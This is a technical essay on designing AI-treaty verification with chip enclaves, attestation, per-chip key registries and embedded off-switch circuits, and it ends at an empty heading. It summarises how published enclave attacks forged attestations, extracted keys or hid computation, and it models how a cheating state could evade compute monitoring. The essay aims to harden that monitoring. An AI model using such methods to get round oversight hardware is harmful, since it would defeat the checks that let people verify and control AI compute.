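# Designing AI treaty verification that survives the compromise of individual enclaves

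## Enclaves, attestation and what a break means for a treaty

An AI treaty might forbid its members to train models above a certain size, or require them to run only models that have passed agreed tests. Under either rule, each side needs a way to verify that the other complies without seeing its trade secrets or military data. Some proposals rely on security hardware that chip makers already build into their processors. This hardware creates an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a protected region of a processor meant to keep its code and data safe from the machine's own operator. An enclave can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software loaded in the enclave. In principle, foreign inspectors who received attestations from every AI chip in a data centre could track what the chips run without entering the building.

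Researchers keep breaking enclaves, and a state that owns the chips has better opportunities to break them than any researcher. Designers of verification systems therefore have to assume that some enclaves will fail and limit what a cheater gains when they do. The prover is the state or company whose chips are under inspection (the "host" in nuclear arms control), and the verifier is the party that checks compliance (the "monitor").

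No such treaty exists, though the US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and set its next round for 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). After a November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks contains the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

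### A data centre with 10,000 chips

Suppose that a prover declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and promises not to train any model above a fixed amount of computation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a centre of this size to show how little cheating it takes to matter. She assumed that each chip performs $10^{15}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) per second, and took as the limit the $10^{24}$ FLOP of a "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty. If the prover secretly diverts a share $f$ of $N$ chips that each run at speed $r$, it reaches a limit $L$ after

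$$t = \frac{L}{f N r}.$$

With one chip in a hundred diverted, Gloria Z put the time at about 100 days. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Hidden chips | Share of the centre | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 32 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 1% | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 10% | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 100% | 28 hours |

Real training runs at well under a chip's rated speed, so these times are underestimates, and a limit ten times higher would make each of them ten times longer. Even so, a verifier can tolerate one chip that it knows nothing about, and probably ten, but not a few hundred. It needs justified confidence that the hidden share is small, which is a much weaker requirement than an unbreakable enclave in every chip.

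### How attestation works

The design differs slightly between vendors, but the sequence is much the same. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it for the enclaves in AMD's server processors.

1. At the factory, the vendor burns a secret into tiny fuses on the chip. A small security processor on the same piece of silicon derives the attestation key from this secret. The attestation key is the secret key with which the chip signs attestations, and whoever copies it can forge them.
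2. When the protected software starts, the security processor measures it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that comes out completely different if a single bit of the software changes. Where start-up has several stages, the hardware folds each stage $s_i$ into a running value, $m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, s_i)$, so that a change to any stage, or to their order, alters the final result.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the hardware places that number, the measurement and the version of its own firmware in a report and signs the report with the attestation key.
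4. The vendor supplies certificates. One certificate carries the vendor's signature on the chip's public key, and further certificates link that signature to the vendor's master key. The master key is the root of trust, the component or key whose honesty everyone assumes and on which every later check rests.
5. The verifier checks that the certificates lead to the vendor's master key, that the signature on the report is valid and that the random number is the one it has just sent. A recording of last month's honest report fails at this point. It then compares the measurement with a list of approved software and the firmware version with a list of known flaws.

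An AI chip adds a complication because it sits in a server beside an ordinary processor (the CPU), which starts the work and feeds the chip data. Gloria Z describes how Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has its own identity and certificate chain. The software that starts up inside the CPU's enclave fetches the AI chip's report and can bundle it with the CPU's. The verifier of the 10,000-chip centre would therefore get much of its evidence about the AI chips through the CPUs next to them.

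Asad and colleagues stress that even a flawless attestation shows only what software was loaded. It doesn't show whether the software is any good, and a program with a back door still gets an accurate measurement. Gloria Z points to a gap that matters more for a treaty. An attestation covers one protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the physical one, and the operator can start another on the same hardware without reporting it. The verifier might then hold valid reports that seem to account for every chip while 1% of the computation goes elsewhere. An attestation also doesn't establish where a machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection over which it travels, and none of them let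 a client be sure that it was sending data to the machine it had checked. A treaty verifier therefore needs more than a count of valid reports to establish how many chips are in a particular hall.

### Why a treaty is harder than cloud computing

Chip makers designed enclaves for the cloud, where a bank or hospital rents computers from a company it does not fully trust. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes an arrangement in which one party runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data inside. The customer wants the enclave to stay secure and will notice if something looks wrong.

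Under a treaty, the prover both runs the chips and owns the work they do, so nobody inside the building has an interest in an honest report. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that AMD's design depends on whoever houses the machine not attacking the hardware. That assumption is tolerable in the cloud, where a provider caught tampering with its customers' servers would lose its business, but in the 10,000-chip centre the host is the party suspected of cheating.

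The prover can also practise its attack. It can buy the same model of server, build a copy of the verification system in a laboratory that inspectors don't know about, and fail there as often as it likes. It would attack the declared centre only with a method that had worked many times on the copies. Attackers of a bank's enclave, by contrast, get few chances at the real machine and risk discovery each time.

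A government may have legal or informal power over a chip maker on its territory, and Gloria Z thinks it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors headquartered in the country under inspection. She adds that a company selling private AI services gains little from hardening them against a hostile state, so a treaty cannot count on the market to close the remaining security gap.

### TEE.fail and the breaks of 2026

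In October 2025, academics at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. In *Poster*, their short conference summary, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that a hobbyist could buy the equipment second-hand for under $1,000. Earlier work had priced comparable equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which the owner of a data centre already has.

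The team extracted keys from Intel servers that were fully up to date and in good standing with Intel's attestation service, and these keys let them sign any report they liked. On AMD's newest server processors, which have an extra protection against earlier attacks of this kind, they extracted signing keys belonging to a program inside the enclave. That defeats the confidentiality AMD promises, though extracting AMD's attestation key would have been a more serious break. The team claims to have extracted attestation keys only "in some cases", as quoted by The Hacker News (2025).

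For AI chips, the result on Nvidia matters most. Nvidia's scheme uses the CPU's enclave as its trust anchor, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains, so Chuang and colleagues could defeat it without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. Having compromised the CPU's attestation, they presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI work with no protection while every check passed. In the example, the verifier would still receive 10,000 valid reports.

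Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist attacks with physical access. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update can fix the weakness in processors already sold. The weakness comes from a choice about memory encryption that both companies' server enclaves share. Schneier objects that people buy enclaves precisely to protect against attackers with physical access. Asad and colleagues side with the vendors and read the attacks as confirmation that the vendors were right to exclude physical access from their guarantees. The dispute hardly matters for a treaty, because the prover has physical access to the hardware and can attempt the attacks that the vendors exclude.

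Further breaks followed in 2026, and several needed no physical access. StackWarp, which a German team disclosed in January, lets whoever controls a server run their own code inside AMD enclaves on five generations of processor design, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). AMD rated the flaw medium severity and had released most of its fixes in July and October 2025. Tom's Hardware covered Fabricked, a software-only attack from April that forges AMD attestation reports, and AMD issued updates for it. The same line of research had produced another attack by September. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, again reports valid attestations forged by software alone.

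DDRop, another attack from September, does require brief physical access to the machine. The equipment costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On a fully updated Intel system, the researchers got an attacker-controlled virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD was more limited, that a simple software patch is not feasible, and that both companies again called the attack out of scope.

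Vendors thus repair software flaws but decline responsibility for physical ones, and both practices cause problems for a treaty. Repairs take time. According to The Hacker News, AMD dated its chip firmware fix for Mior 12 August but planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware only in December, about three months after the researchers published. Repairs also depend on the machine's owner. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* asks all parties to install its updates so that a verifier can compare a machine's report with a signed reference for the repaired version. A prover that wants to cheat has every reason to delay these updates and can easily find innocent explanations for doing so.

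Gloria Z argues that complex systems always have bugs, and that despite such a record, years of hostile testing and more open chip designs could make enclaves much stronger. AMD's conduct gives this some support. Asad and colleagues note that its current firmware checks for one class of physical attack at start-up and includes the result in the attestation. But the price of a physical attack has fallen from an estimated $170,000 to under $1,000 and then to under $200, and a treaty signed in the next few years would have to rely on chips that exist or are already in design. It is therefore sensible to plan on the assumption that a determined state can break any enclave now on sale.

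### Three kinds of compromise

How much a break costs the treaty depends on what exactly has failed.

If a single chip's key leaks, the prover can forge reports that appear to come from that chip and use the real chip however it likes, but at one chip's speed it would need 32 years to reach the limit. If the leaked key belongs to a CPU with eight AI chips behind it, a common arrangement, the time falls to about four years. Either is tolerable. The danger is that the key could be used for other machines too. Once Chuang and colleagues had one good key, they could sign forged reports on any CPU, so a verifier that checks only whether a key is genuine might accept reports for the entire hall from one compromised server. Since their disclosure, some users of enclaves have begun to accept only particular CPUs that they know are in secure locations.

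A method that works on every chip of a given model compromises the whole product line. TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior are breaks of this kind, even though each demonstration involved only a few machines. Such a break lets the prover choose its hidden share, subject to the labour involved and the risk that someone notices. With 100 hidden chips, it exceeds the limit in under four months. The break also harms honest provers, because once it is public, the verifier can no longer tell which of the 10,000 reports to believe, and all of them become doubtful on the same day.

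Anyone who holds the vendor's signing key, or can pressure those who do, can certify new attestation keys and so produce valid reports for any software without possessing a chip, as Gloria Z points out. They can do this without opening a server or leaving a mark on any processor. Asad and colleagues observe that AMD's enclaves replace trust in many parties with trust in one. That suits a cloud customer well enough, but in a treaty a single stolen or commandeered key could falsify the evidence from every data centre that uses that vendor's chips, so who holds these keys is a question for the treaty itself.

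### The covert adversary

A treaty member is usually unwilling to attack openly and indefinitely. If it were willing, there would be little room for verification. Aumann and Lindell formally defined this kind of opponent in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a 2007 cryptography paper. Cryptographers had mostly designed protocols either for parties that follow the rules but try to learn too much, or for parties that will do anything. Aumann and Lindell thought the first assumption too trusting for many real settings, and protection against the second kind of party excessive and computationally demanding. Their covert adversary may break any rule but does not want to be caught. A protocol is secure against it if honest parties catch an attempt to cheat with at least some stated probability, which need not be close to one.

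For a treaty, this leads to a simple condition. Let $p$ be the probability of detection, $C$ the cost to the cheater of being caught and $G$ the gain from cheating. Cheating is a bad bet when

$$p \times C > G.$$

If exposure would harm a state five times as much as a secret training run would benefit it, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. This assumes that the state keeps the benefit even when caught. If exposure also takes away the benefit, the threshold drops to one in six. Reaching these odds of detection is far easier than making 10,000 chips perfectly secure.

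A broken enclave can make this condition impossible to meet. DDRop reports that the attackers could restore what they had altered, leaving no sign of interference on the victim machine, and Chuang and colleagues showed that the operator of one financial system built on Intel enclaves could profit from a break without being detected. If attestation is the verifier's only source of evidence, a silent break of the product line takes $p$ close to zero, and then no penalty $C$ is large enough, because $pC$ is also close to zero. The verifier therefore has to raise $p$ with checks that the prover could not rehearse against in its laboratory, such as an inspector's unannounced choice of which server to open.

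The other two quantities are political and can change. $C$ shrinks if the prover can blame a failed check on a faulty cable, or if its rivals would rather avoid a confrontation. $G$ may be enormous if leaders believe that the first state to build a much more capable system will dominate the rest. A state that believed this might stop caring about exposure. In the example, it could use all 10,000 chips for the forbidden run and pass the limit in 28 hours. Against such a prover, the time between the alarm and a response matters more than the probability of detection.

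## Keys that differ from chip to chip

A prover that opens one chip and reads its secrets gains control of that chip, which the treaty can tolerate. Whether the prover gains more depends on what else relies on the same secrets. Designers can give every chip the same secret, let chips sign anonymously as members of a group, give each chip its own key, or keep secrets off the chip.

### One secret for every chip

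Secret Network is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It has offered private transactions since September 2020. Users encrypt their transactions, and Intel enclaves on the network's computers decrypt and process them. So that any of these computers can do this, every enclave holds the same secret 32-byte "seed", from which it derives the keys to all messages and account balances.

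In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues surveyed attacks on Intel's older enclaves and then tested two commercial services, including Secret Network. In 2022 they bought a server and registered it as an ordinary member, without the deposit of about $35,000 required of computers that propose new ledger entries. The existing enclaves verified the server's attestation and sent it the seed. The researchers extracted the seed from their machine and could then have read every user's balances and transfers since the launch, because the seed had never changed. They could not steal funds or rewrite the ledger, because its integrity did not depend on the enclaves.

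The network froze registration on 4 October 2022, eight weeks after the underlying flaw became public. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' own summary, the network's developers estimated that 4% of the computers registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. But a careful attacker could have prepared the theft without leaving a trace in the registration data, so nobody knows whether someone else had already taken the seed.

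After the incident, Secret Network continued to share a single master key among all its validating computers, and Chuang and colleagues obtained that key through one enclave when they tested TEE.fail. Responding to a related disclosure, Secret Network said that a recent upgrade had mitigated the weakness and that data was safe. That statement appears to conflict with the TEE.fail result, unless the researchers ran their test before the upgrade.

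Each of these servers already had its own attestation key. The shared secret came from the application running on top, and a treaty's monitoring software could have the same flaw. If every enclave used the same key to encrypt records of AI work, any member state could extract it from a chip in its own laboratory and read its rivals' records. If the shared key were also used to sign reports, that state could forge incriminating ones in a rival's name.

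Dividing the chips into batches limits the damage. Van Schaik and colleagues also broke PowerDVD, a program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, and advised its maker to sort customers into small groups with different disc keys. The maker could then trace a pirated film to one group and withdraw that group's key without affecting other customers.

### Group signatures

Intel's first attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), gave each processor its own private key but hid which processor had signed. The processor generated the key in an exchange with Intel that never revealed the key to Intel. According to Intel, a valid signature established that a member of a valid group had signed. In the scheme's "unlinkable" mode, not even Intel could tell which processor had signed, or whether two signatures came from the same one. This made sense for home computers, whose owners would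 not want every online service to recognise their processor.

Under this scheme, an attacker who opens one chip gets one member's key. For a verifier trying to count chips, that is as bad as a shared secret, because 10,000 signatures from one stolen key look the same as one signature from each of 10,000 chips. Intel could block a leaked private key once it had a copy, but a cheating prover would be unlikely to provide one.

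According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025, and its newer products support only the replacement scheme, in which each device has its own key. Any treaty that relies on current Intel servers will therefore have to work with keys that differ from chip to chip.

### A key for each chip

Under the newer scheme, each machine has a certification key that Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines as unique to the processor package or platform. Intel issues each key a certificate containing an identifier for that platform. AMD's fuse-based attestation keys also differ from chip to chip.

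An attacker who extracts the keys from one of these chips can impersonate only that chip, and every report the attacker forges carries the same platform identifier. On Intel chips, the certification key signs an attestation key, which signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues used one extracted certification key to sign attestation keys that they had made themselves. A verifier that counted attestation keys could therefore mistake one compromised chip for many. It must instead count platform identifiers, which the attacker cannot change without invalidating Intel's signature on the certificate.

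### Chips with no secret to steal

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across an AI chip. Each circuit blocks some essential operation unless it has recently received a licence:

1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. An authorising body signs a licence for that number with a private key that it keeps elsewhere.
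3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key wired into the silicon and, if it is valid, permits a set number of further operations.

An attacker who opens the chip finds only the public key, which the authorising body could publish anyway. The attacker can still try to disable the circuits in that chip, but has to repeat the physical work on each additional chip. Petrie estimates that each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

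However, a chip without a secret cannot sign anything. A laptop could send any message that the chip could, so the verifier learns nothing reliable about what the chip is running. The design is therefore better suited to limiting how much computation a state may use than which models it may run. It can also restrict use to declared chips. In one of Petrie's variants, the circuit replaces the random number with its own identity number and a counter, so each licence works in only one circuit. The authorising body could then refuse licences for undeclared chips.

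The valuable secret is now the authorising body's private key. A thief who took it could license every chip without limit, so Petrie suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign together. A treaty could use both such circuits to limit computation and individual chip keys to collect reports.

### What a copied key can still do

A private key is a number, so it works as well in another computer as in the chip it came from. Van Schaik and colleagues built an emulator that, with one leaked Intel key, could run enclave software on AMD, ARM or Apple processors and still pass Intel's checks. A prover with a copied key could move the real chip to an undeclared hall and have a cheap server respond in its place. It could also use the key to fake responses from chips that never existed.

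The remedy is a registry of declared chips. Each entry would tie one hardware identity to one place and, for an AI chip, name the CPU it sits behind. The verifier would then catch an Nvidia attestation borrowed from another computer, as in TEE.fail. If that computer were registered, its AI chip would appear behind a CPU that didn't match the registry, and if it weren't, the verifier would reject the chip as unregistered.

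If the prover submits a list of certificates for the registry, it can include machines located elsewhere. Inspectors would do better to enrol each chip in person, by connecting to it directly, sending it a fresh random number and recording the key that signs the reply. Enrolling chips in person also guards against a vendor that certifies keys for chips that don't exist, a risk that otherwise depends on who controls the certificate authority.

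Simpler registries already exist. Google publishes one for its cloud, and verification software from Flashbots, a blockchain company, looks up the platform identifier from an Intel certificate there to check whether the machine belongs to Google. This works only for Google, and Flashbots would prefer an ownership endorsement designed by Intel that any provider could adopt. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, keeps a public registry that links Intel and AMD hardware identities to verified facilities. According to zkVerify (2025), which belongs to the alliance, members can add entries but not erase them, and several members check and sign each one. Both registries help customers learn whose building a server is in. A treaty registry would also have to be complete and raise an alarm when the same identity appeared twice.

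### Catching duplicates

Suppose the verifier challenges all 10,000 chips within the same few minutes and accepts one report from each registered identity. A prover that tries to cover the whole hall with one stolen key will produce 10,000 reports with the same identifier, and the verifier will reject all but one. If the prover uses a key stolen from a chip in another country, the real chip will report as well, and the same identity will appear in two places. The verifier can detect this duplicate only if all treaty members share a registry, or at least compare the identities in their separate registries.

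A repeated identifier can have an innocent explanation. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that all protected virtual machines on an Intel processor have access to the same platform identifier, so one honest server can produce several reports that carry it. Cloud operators also move running virtual machines between servers. To avoid constant false alarms, the treaty would have to designate one monitoring program per machine and count only its reports.

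The table shows how many false reports a prover could get accepted in one round after opening a single chip in the 10,000-chip centre. Without a registry, the verifier accepts any report with a genuine signature. With one, it also checks each identity, or each group and its declared size, and rejects any surplus reports.

| Arrangement | What the attacker holds | False reports without a registry | False reports with a registry |
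|---|---|---|---|
| One secret for all chips | Every chip's secret | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One anonymous group of 10,000 | One member's key | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 anonymous groups of 100 | One member's key | 10,000 | 100 |
| A key for each chip | That chip's key | 10,000 | 1 |
| Public key only | No secret | 0 (chips cannot sign reports) | 0 (chips cannot sign reports) |

Individual keys without a registry are no better than a shared secret for this purpose, and a registry does little good if it doesn't distinguish between chips. If the verifier can't tell apart the chips within each group of $g$, a prover with stolen keys from $k$ different groups can pass at most $k \times g$ false reports in a round. Each false report frees one chip for the forbidden run. With groups of 100, one stolen key can therefore hide 100 chips, enough to pass the training limit in under four months, compared with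 only one chip when every chip has its own identity. To hide 100 chips under individual keys, the prover would have to extract 100 keys, or 13 if each belongs to a CPU that attests for eight AI chips, so the price of each extraction begins to matter.

### Tying a key to a place

Duplicate alarms cannot catch a prover that removes one chip and uses a copy of its key to respond from the declared hall. The chip's identity still appears only once and, as far as anyone can tell remotely, in the expected place. The table therefore lists 1 rather than 0.

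Rezabek and colleagues try to close this gap with a second piece of hardware. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that has its own key and records what the machine loaded at startup. Their protocol checks that the enclave's report and the TPM's report describe the same software on the same physical machine. An attacker who has copied the enclave's key would also need a matching report from a TPM that the data centre's operator had certified. The team ran the protocol on Intel servers in Google's cloud and proved it secure against a host whose software is malicious.

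The proof does not cover an owner who takes the machine apart. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. Under a treaty, the operator is the prover, so inspectors or a joint body would have to certify the TPMs instead. Even then, both components would sit in the prover's building. The protocol makes it harder to fake a chip's presence, but a verifier still needs a way to check whether the chip is there without relying on the prover's hardware.

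Chips could also report their own location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as a way for owners to show they have not passed chips on to restricted buyers. But if the only evidence of location is a statement signed with the chip's key, anyone who steals the key can sign a false statement.

### Certificates that expire

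The registry can also limit how long a stolen key stays useful. Suppose it issues each chip a one-week certificate for a working key, and the chip replaces that key at each renewal. If chips report every hour, a thief with one working key can forge up to 168 reports before the certificate expires, compared with 43,800 under a five-year certificate.

On Secret Network, an enclave's admission did not expire. Enclaves stored the seed on disk so that they would not have to repeat attestation after every restart or upgrade. SGX.Fail warns that an attacker who had registered a vulnerable machine before the freeze could therefore extract the seed at any time afterwards. Requiring periodic renewal, with a new seed each time, would have shut such machines out of later transactions.

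Expiry gives much less protection against a thief who has the chip's long-term key, because that thief can answer the renewal challenge as well as the chip can. For at least some chips, renewal should therefore require something beyond the key, such as an inspector's visit. Very short certificate lifetimes also cause problems for honest provers. If one renewal in 10,000 fails for innocent reasons, the example centre will have about 52 unexplained lapses a year with weekly certificates and 365 with daily ones. Petrie proposes chips that stop working when their licences expire, and recommends validity periods of several days so that operators have time to restore a broken connection.

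### Keys that grow in the silicon

When a vendor burns a secret into a chip's fuses, the verifier has to trust that nobody kept a copy. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of enclave hardware to accept. She names one way to avoid this trust, the physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variations yield a secret that is hard to copy.

In a common type, the chip reads a block of memory cells just after power-on. The cells are identical in design, but microscopic differences make each tend to settle at 0 or 1, in a pattern specific to that chip. Some cells change value from one start to the next, so the chip also stores correction data that lets it recover the same pattern every time. It hashes the pattern into a private key and gives inspectors the matching public key for the registry. The private key never has to be in a factory database,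 and a chip without power has no stored key to read. Some protective enclosures similarly derive a key from small differences in their own walls.

A PUF does not protect a key in use. The chip has to reconstruct the key to sign, and Chuang and colleagues obtained Intel's key from a single signing operation. An attacker could take a PUF-derived key the same way if it passed through the same exposed memory. It is also impossible to replace the variations in a finished chip. Designers can work around this by hashing a version number into the key, so that a chip gets a new one after an update, but an attacker who has learned the underlying pattern can compute the new key too.

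### Protecting past records

Intel's certification key already changes this way. The machine derives the key from its own identity and the security level of its low-level software, so a repaired machine signs with a new key. A thief who copied only the old key cannot pass for a repaired machine, as long as the registry stops accepting that key.

Records from before the theft need separate protection. A cheating prover might break a chip on day 200 and then want to rewrite its log for day 150. One defence is for the chip to replace its logging key every day with a hash of the previous one,

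$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i),$$

and erase the old key. Because nobody can feasibly run a hash backwards, a thief who takes $K_{200}$ cannot compute $K_{150}$ and so cannot produce a valid seal for the altered record. The same method keeps old encrypted records confidential, provided that the chip used the daily keys to encrypt them and no other copy survives. Secret Network had no such protection, and van Schaik and colleagues point out that even a new seed could not restore the privacy of earlier transactions.

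To stop the prover from rewriting old logs, the verifier can also collect a daily commitment from each chip. This is a hash that binds the prover to the log without revealing it. The verifier stores these hashes itself, so the protection does not depend on the chip erasing anything. Neither method protects records made after the break, because anyone who holds $K_{200}$ can compute $K_{201}$ and every later key. Mixing in fresh random numbers does not prevent this while the prover still controls the broken chip, because the prover can read those numbers too.

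## The cost of breaking many chips instead of one

With individual keys and a registry, a prover that wants to hide 100 chips has to repeat its attack on chip after chip. Its total cost is roughly

$$\text{total cost} = F + c \cdot N,$$

where $F$ is the cost of finding an attack that works, $c$ the cost of repeating it on each chip, and $N$ the number of chips the prover needs. Designers can try to raise $F$ or $c$, and which of the two matters more depends on $N$.

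Smartcard evaluators already make this split. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, laboratories score an attack in two phases. In the first, an attacker works out the method and writes a step-by-step script, which a different attacker follows on another card in the second. Each phase earns points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment, and a higher total means a harder attack. Time counts for more in the second phase, where work lasting over a month earns 8 points instead of 5. If the first phase yields a master key that all the cards share, the script can include the key, so the second phase scores no points and $c$ in the formula is zero.

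Thiebeauld (2015) gives a sample rating for extracting a secret key from a security chip. Finding the method takes an expert up to a month and requires closely guarded design information, for a total of 17 points. A less skilled attacker can then repeat it in under a day using only public information, for a total of 9 points. ENISA calls full sharing by the first attacker a worst case, since rival criminal gangs might not share, but laboratories working for the same government would.

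The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on $N$. Each attack costs $10 million to find.

| Cost of repeating the attack on one chip | Total for 100 chips | Total for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing (a software flaw) | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1,000 (a day of skilled work) | $10.1 million | $20 million |
| $100,000 (slow work in a specialised laboratory) | $20 million | $1.01 billion |

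The most laborious attack costs about a hundred times as much as exploiting the software flaw for 10,000 chips, but only twice as much for 100. A prover can also acquire undeclared chips instead of breaking declared ones, so once breaking a chip costs more than smuggling one, raising $c$ further adds no protection unless the treaty also controls smuggling.

### What raises each cost

Once a prover has written a program that exploits a software flaw, it can run that program overnight on every server of the same model without opening any of them, so $c$ is close to zero. Fabricked and Mior, this year's software-only forgeries of AMD attestations, are attacks of this kind. The only barrier to such attacks is $F$, which also falls sharply if researchers publish the flaw and stays low until every machine is patched.

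Designers raise $F$ mainly by giving the attacker less to search. O'Gara and colleagues suggest moving the monitoring functions to small, separate security components, proving mathematically that the most critical ones behave as intended, and having protective measures check and trigger one another so that an attacker can't study each in isolation. Replacing AI chips every two or three years also raises $F$ if each generation fixes the known flaws of the last, because the attacker has to start again each time. A cheating prover would prefer to keep its old, compromised chips, so the treaty would have to set a retirement date. The instruments for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper, which lowers $F$.

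To raise $c$, designers need obstacles that the attacker must overcome again on every chip, such as individual keys. Another obstacle is packaging that is awkward to work with, which O'Gara and colleagues think would make it costlier to industrialize an attack.

### AI systems that search for flaws

AI may lower $F$ by doing part of the expert's work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete unaided. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI considers it unclear whether a faster trend has begun. The tests cover a narrow set of cyber tasks,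 and models that are good at these are more likely to find firmware flaws than to replace hands-on laboratory work. A fall in $F$ does the most damage for firmware flaws, because their $c$ is near zero.

Defenders can use the same AI systems. Gloria Z expects AI's cyber skills to raise the standard that enclaves must meet, but also to speed up the work of meeting it. Chip makers have the full plans and can search a design for flaws before they manufacture it, whereas an outside attacker usually starts from the finished product. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys methods for finding such flaws and includes an AI accelerator as a case study.

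The defenders' advantage is greatest before manufacture, because the vendor can update firmware later but cannot redesign a chip it has sold. If the 4.7-month doubling continued through a chip's three-year life, attackers would end up with AI systems that can complete tasks about 200 times as long as the systems that checked the original design could. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even if it were much slower, a clean security review in the year of manufacture would be weak evidence about $F$ three years later, and defenders would have to keep searching for flaws in chips already in use.

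### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

The most detailed proposal for raising $c$ is Petrie's embedded off-switch, which scatters thousands of licence-checking circuits across each AI chip. The idea of chips that need permission to run is older. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) traces it to a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Petrie had also proposed a version that used security firmware already on the chip, but a skilled physical attacker might defeat that version at a single point.

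In the newer design, each circuit, or security block, performs a small task that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. It performs the task only while it has some usage allowance left:

1. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. A valid licence raises it by a set amount.
3. Each operation that the block permits lowers it by one.
4. At zero, the block stops doing its task and the chip's calculations go wrong.

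Petrie compares this to a deadman's switch, which acts when someone stops pressing it. A disconnected chip runs out of allowance, so nobody has to send it an "off" signal, which a prover could block by disconnecting or shielding the machine.

The prover can't reuse an old licence, because each licence answers a fresh 128-bit random number. Suppose there are a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. That comes to 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new random number matches one of them is about $10^{-26}$. (Petrie arrives at 36 trillion, apparently through a slip in the multiplication, but the risk is negligible either way.)

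To disable the blocks physically, an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic they control. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie doesn't estimate the cost of the attack, but if disabling one block cost $100 and the attacker had to disable 5,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks, $c$ would be $500,000.

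Having many blocks does not protect against a flaw they all share. If the licence check contains a logical error, or if some calculations can take a route that no block controls, one program could defeat all 10,000 blocks. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the chip's layout for such routes and mixing blocks of several designs. Some blocks would use a stored counter instead of random numbers, and others would use a secret key shared with the authorising body, in case quantum computers break the usual signatures.

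Another variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authorising body share 10,000 secret bits. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An eavesdropper would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which takes around $2^{25}$, or 34 million, attempts. With a one-second delay per attempt, this would take about a year. However, a physical attacker could steal the shared secret from a block, so Petrie would make each block's secret unique.

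Nvidia opposes chip kill switches in general, arguing that they "create single points of failure". It cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in back door in which researchers found serious flaws. Using thousands of independent blocks addresses part of this objection, but the authorising body remains a single point of failure. Anyone who destroyed all copies of its signing keys would permanently disable every chip, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places.

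### The transistor budget

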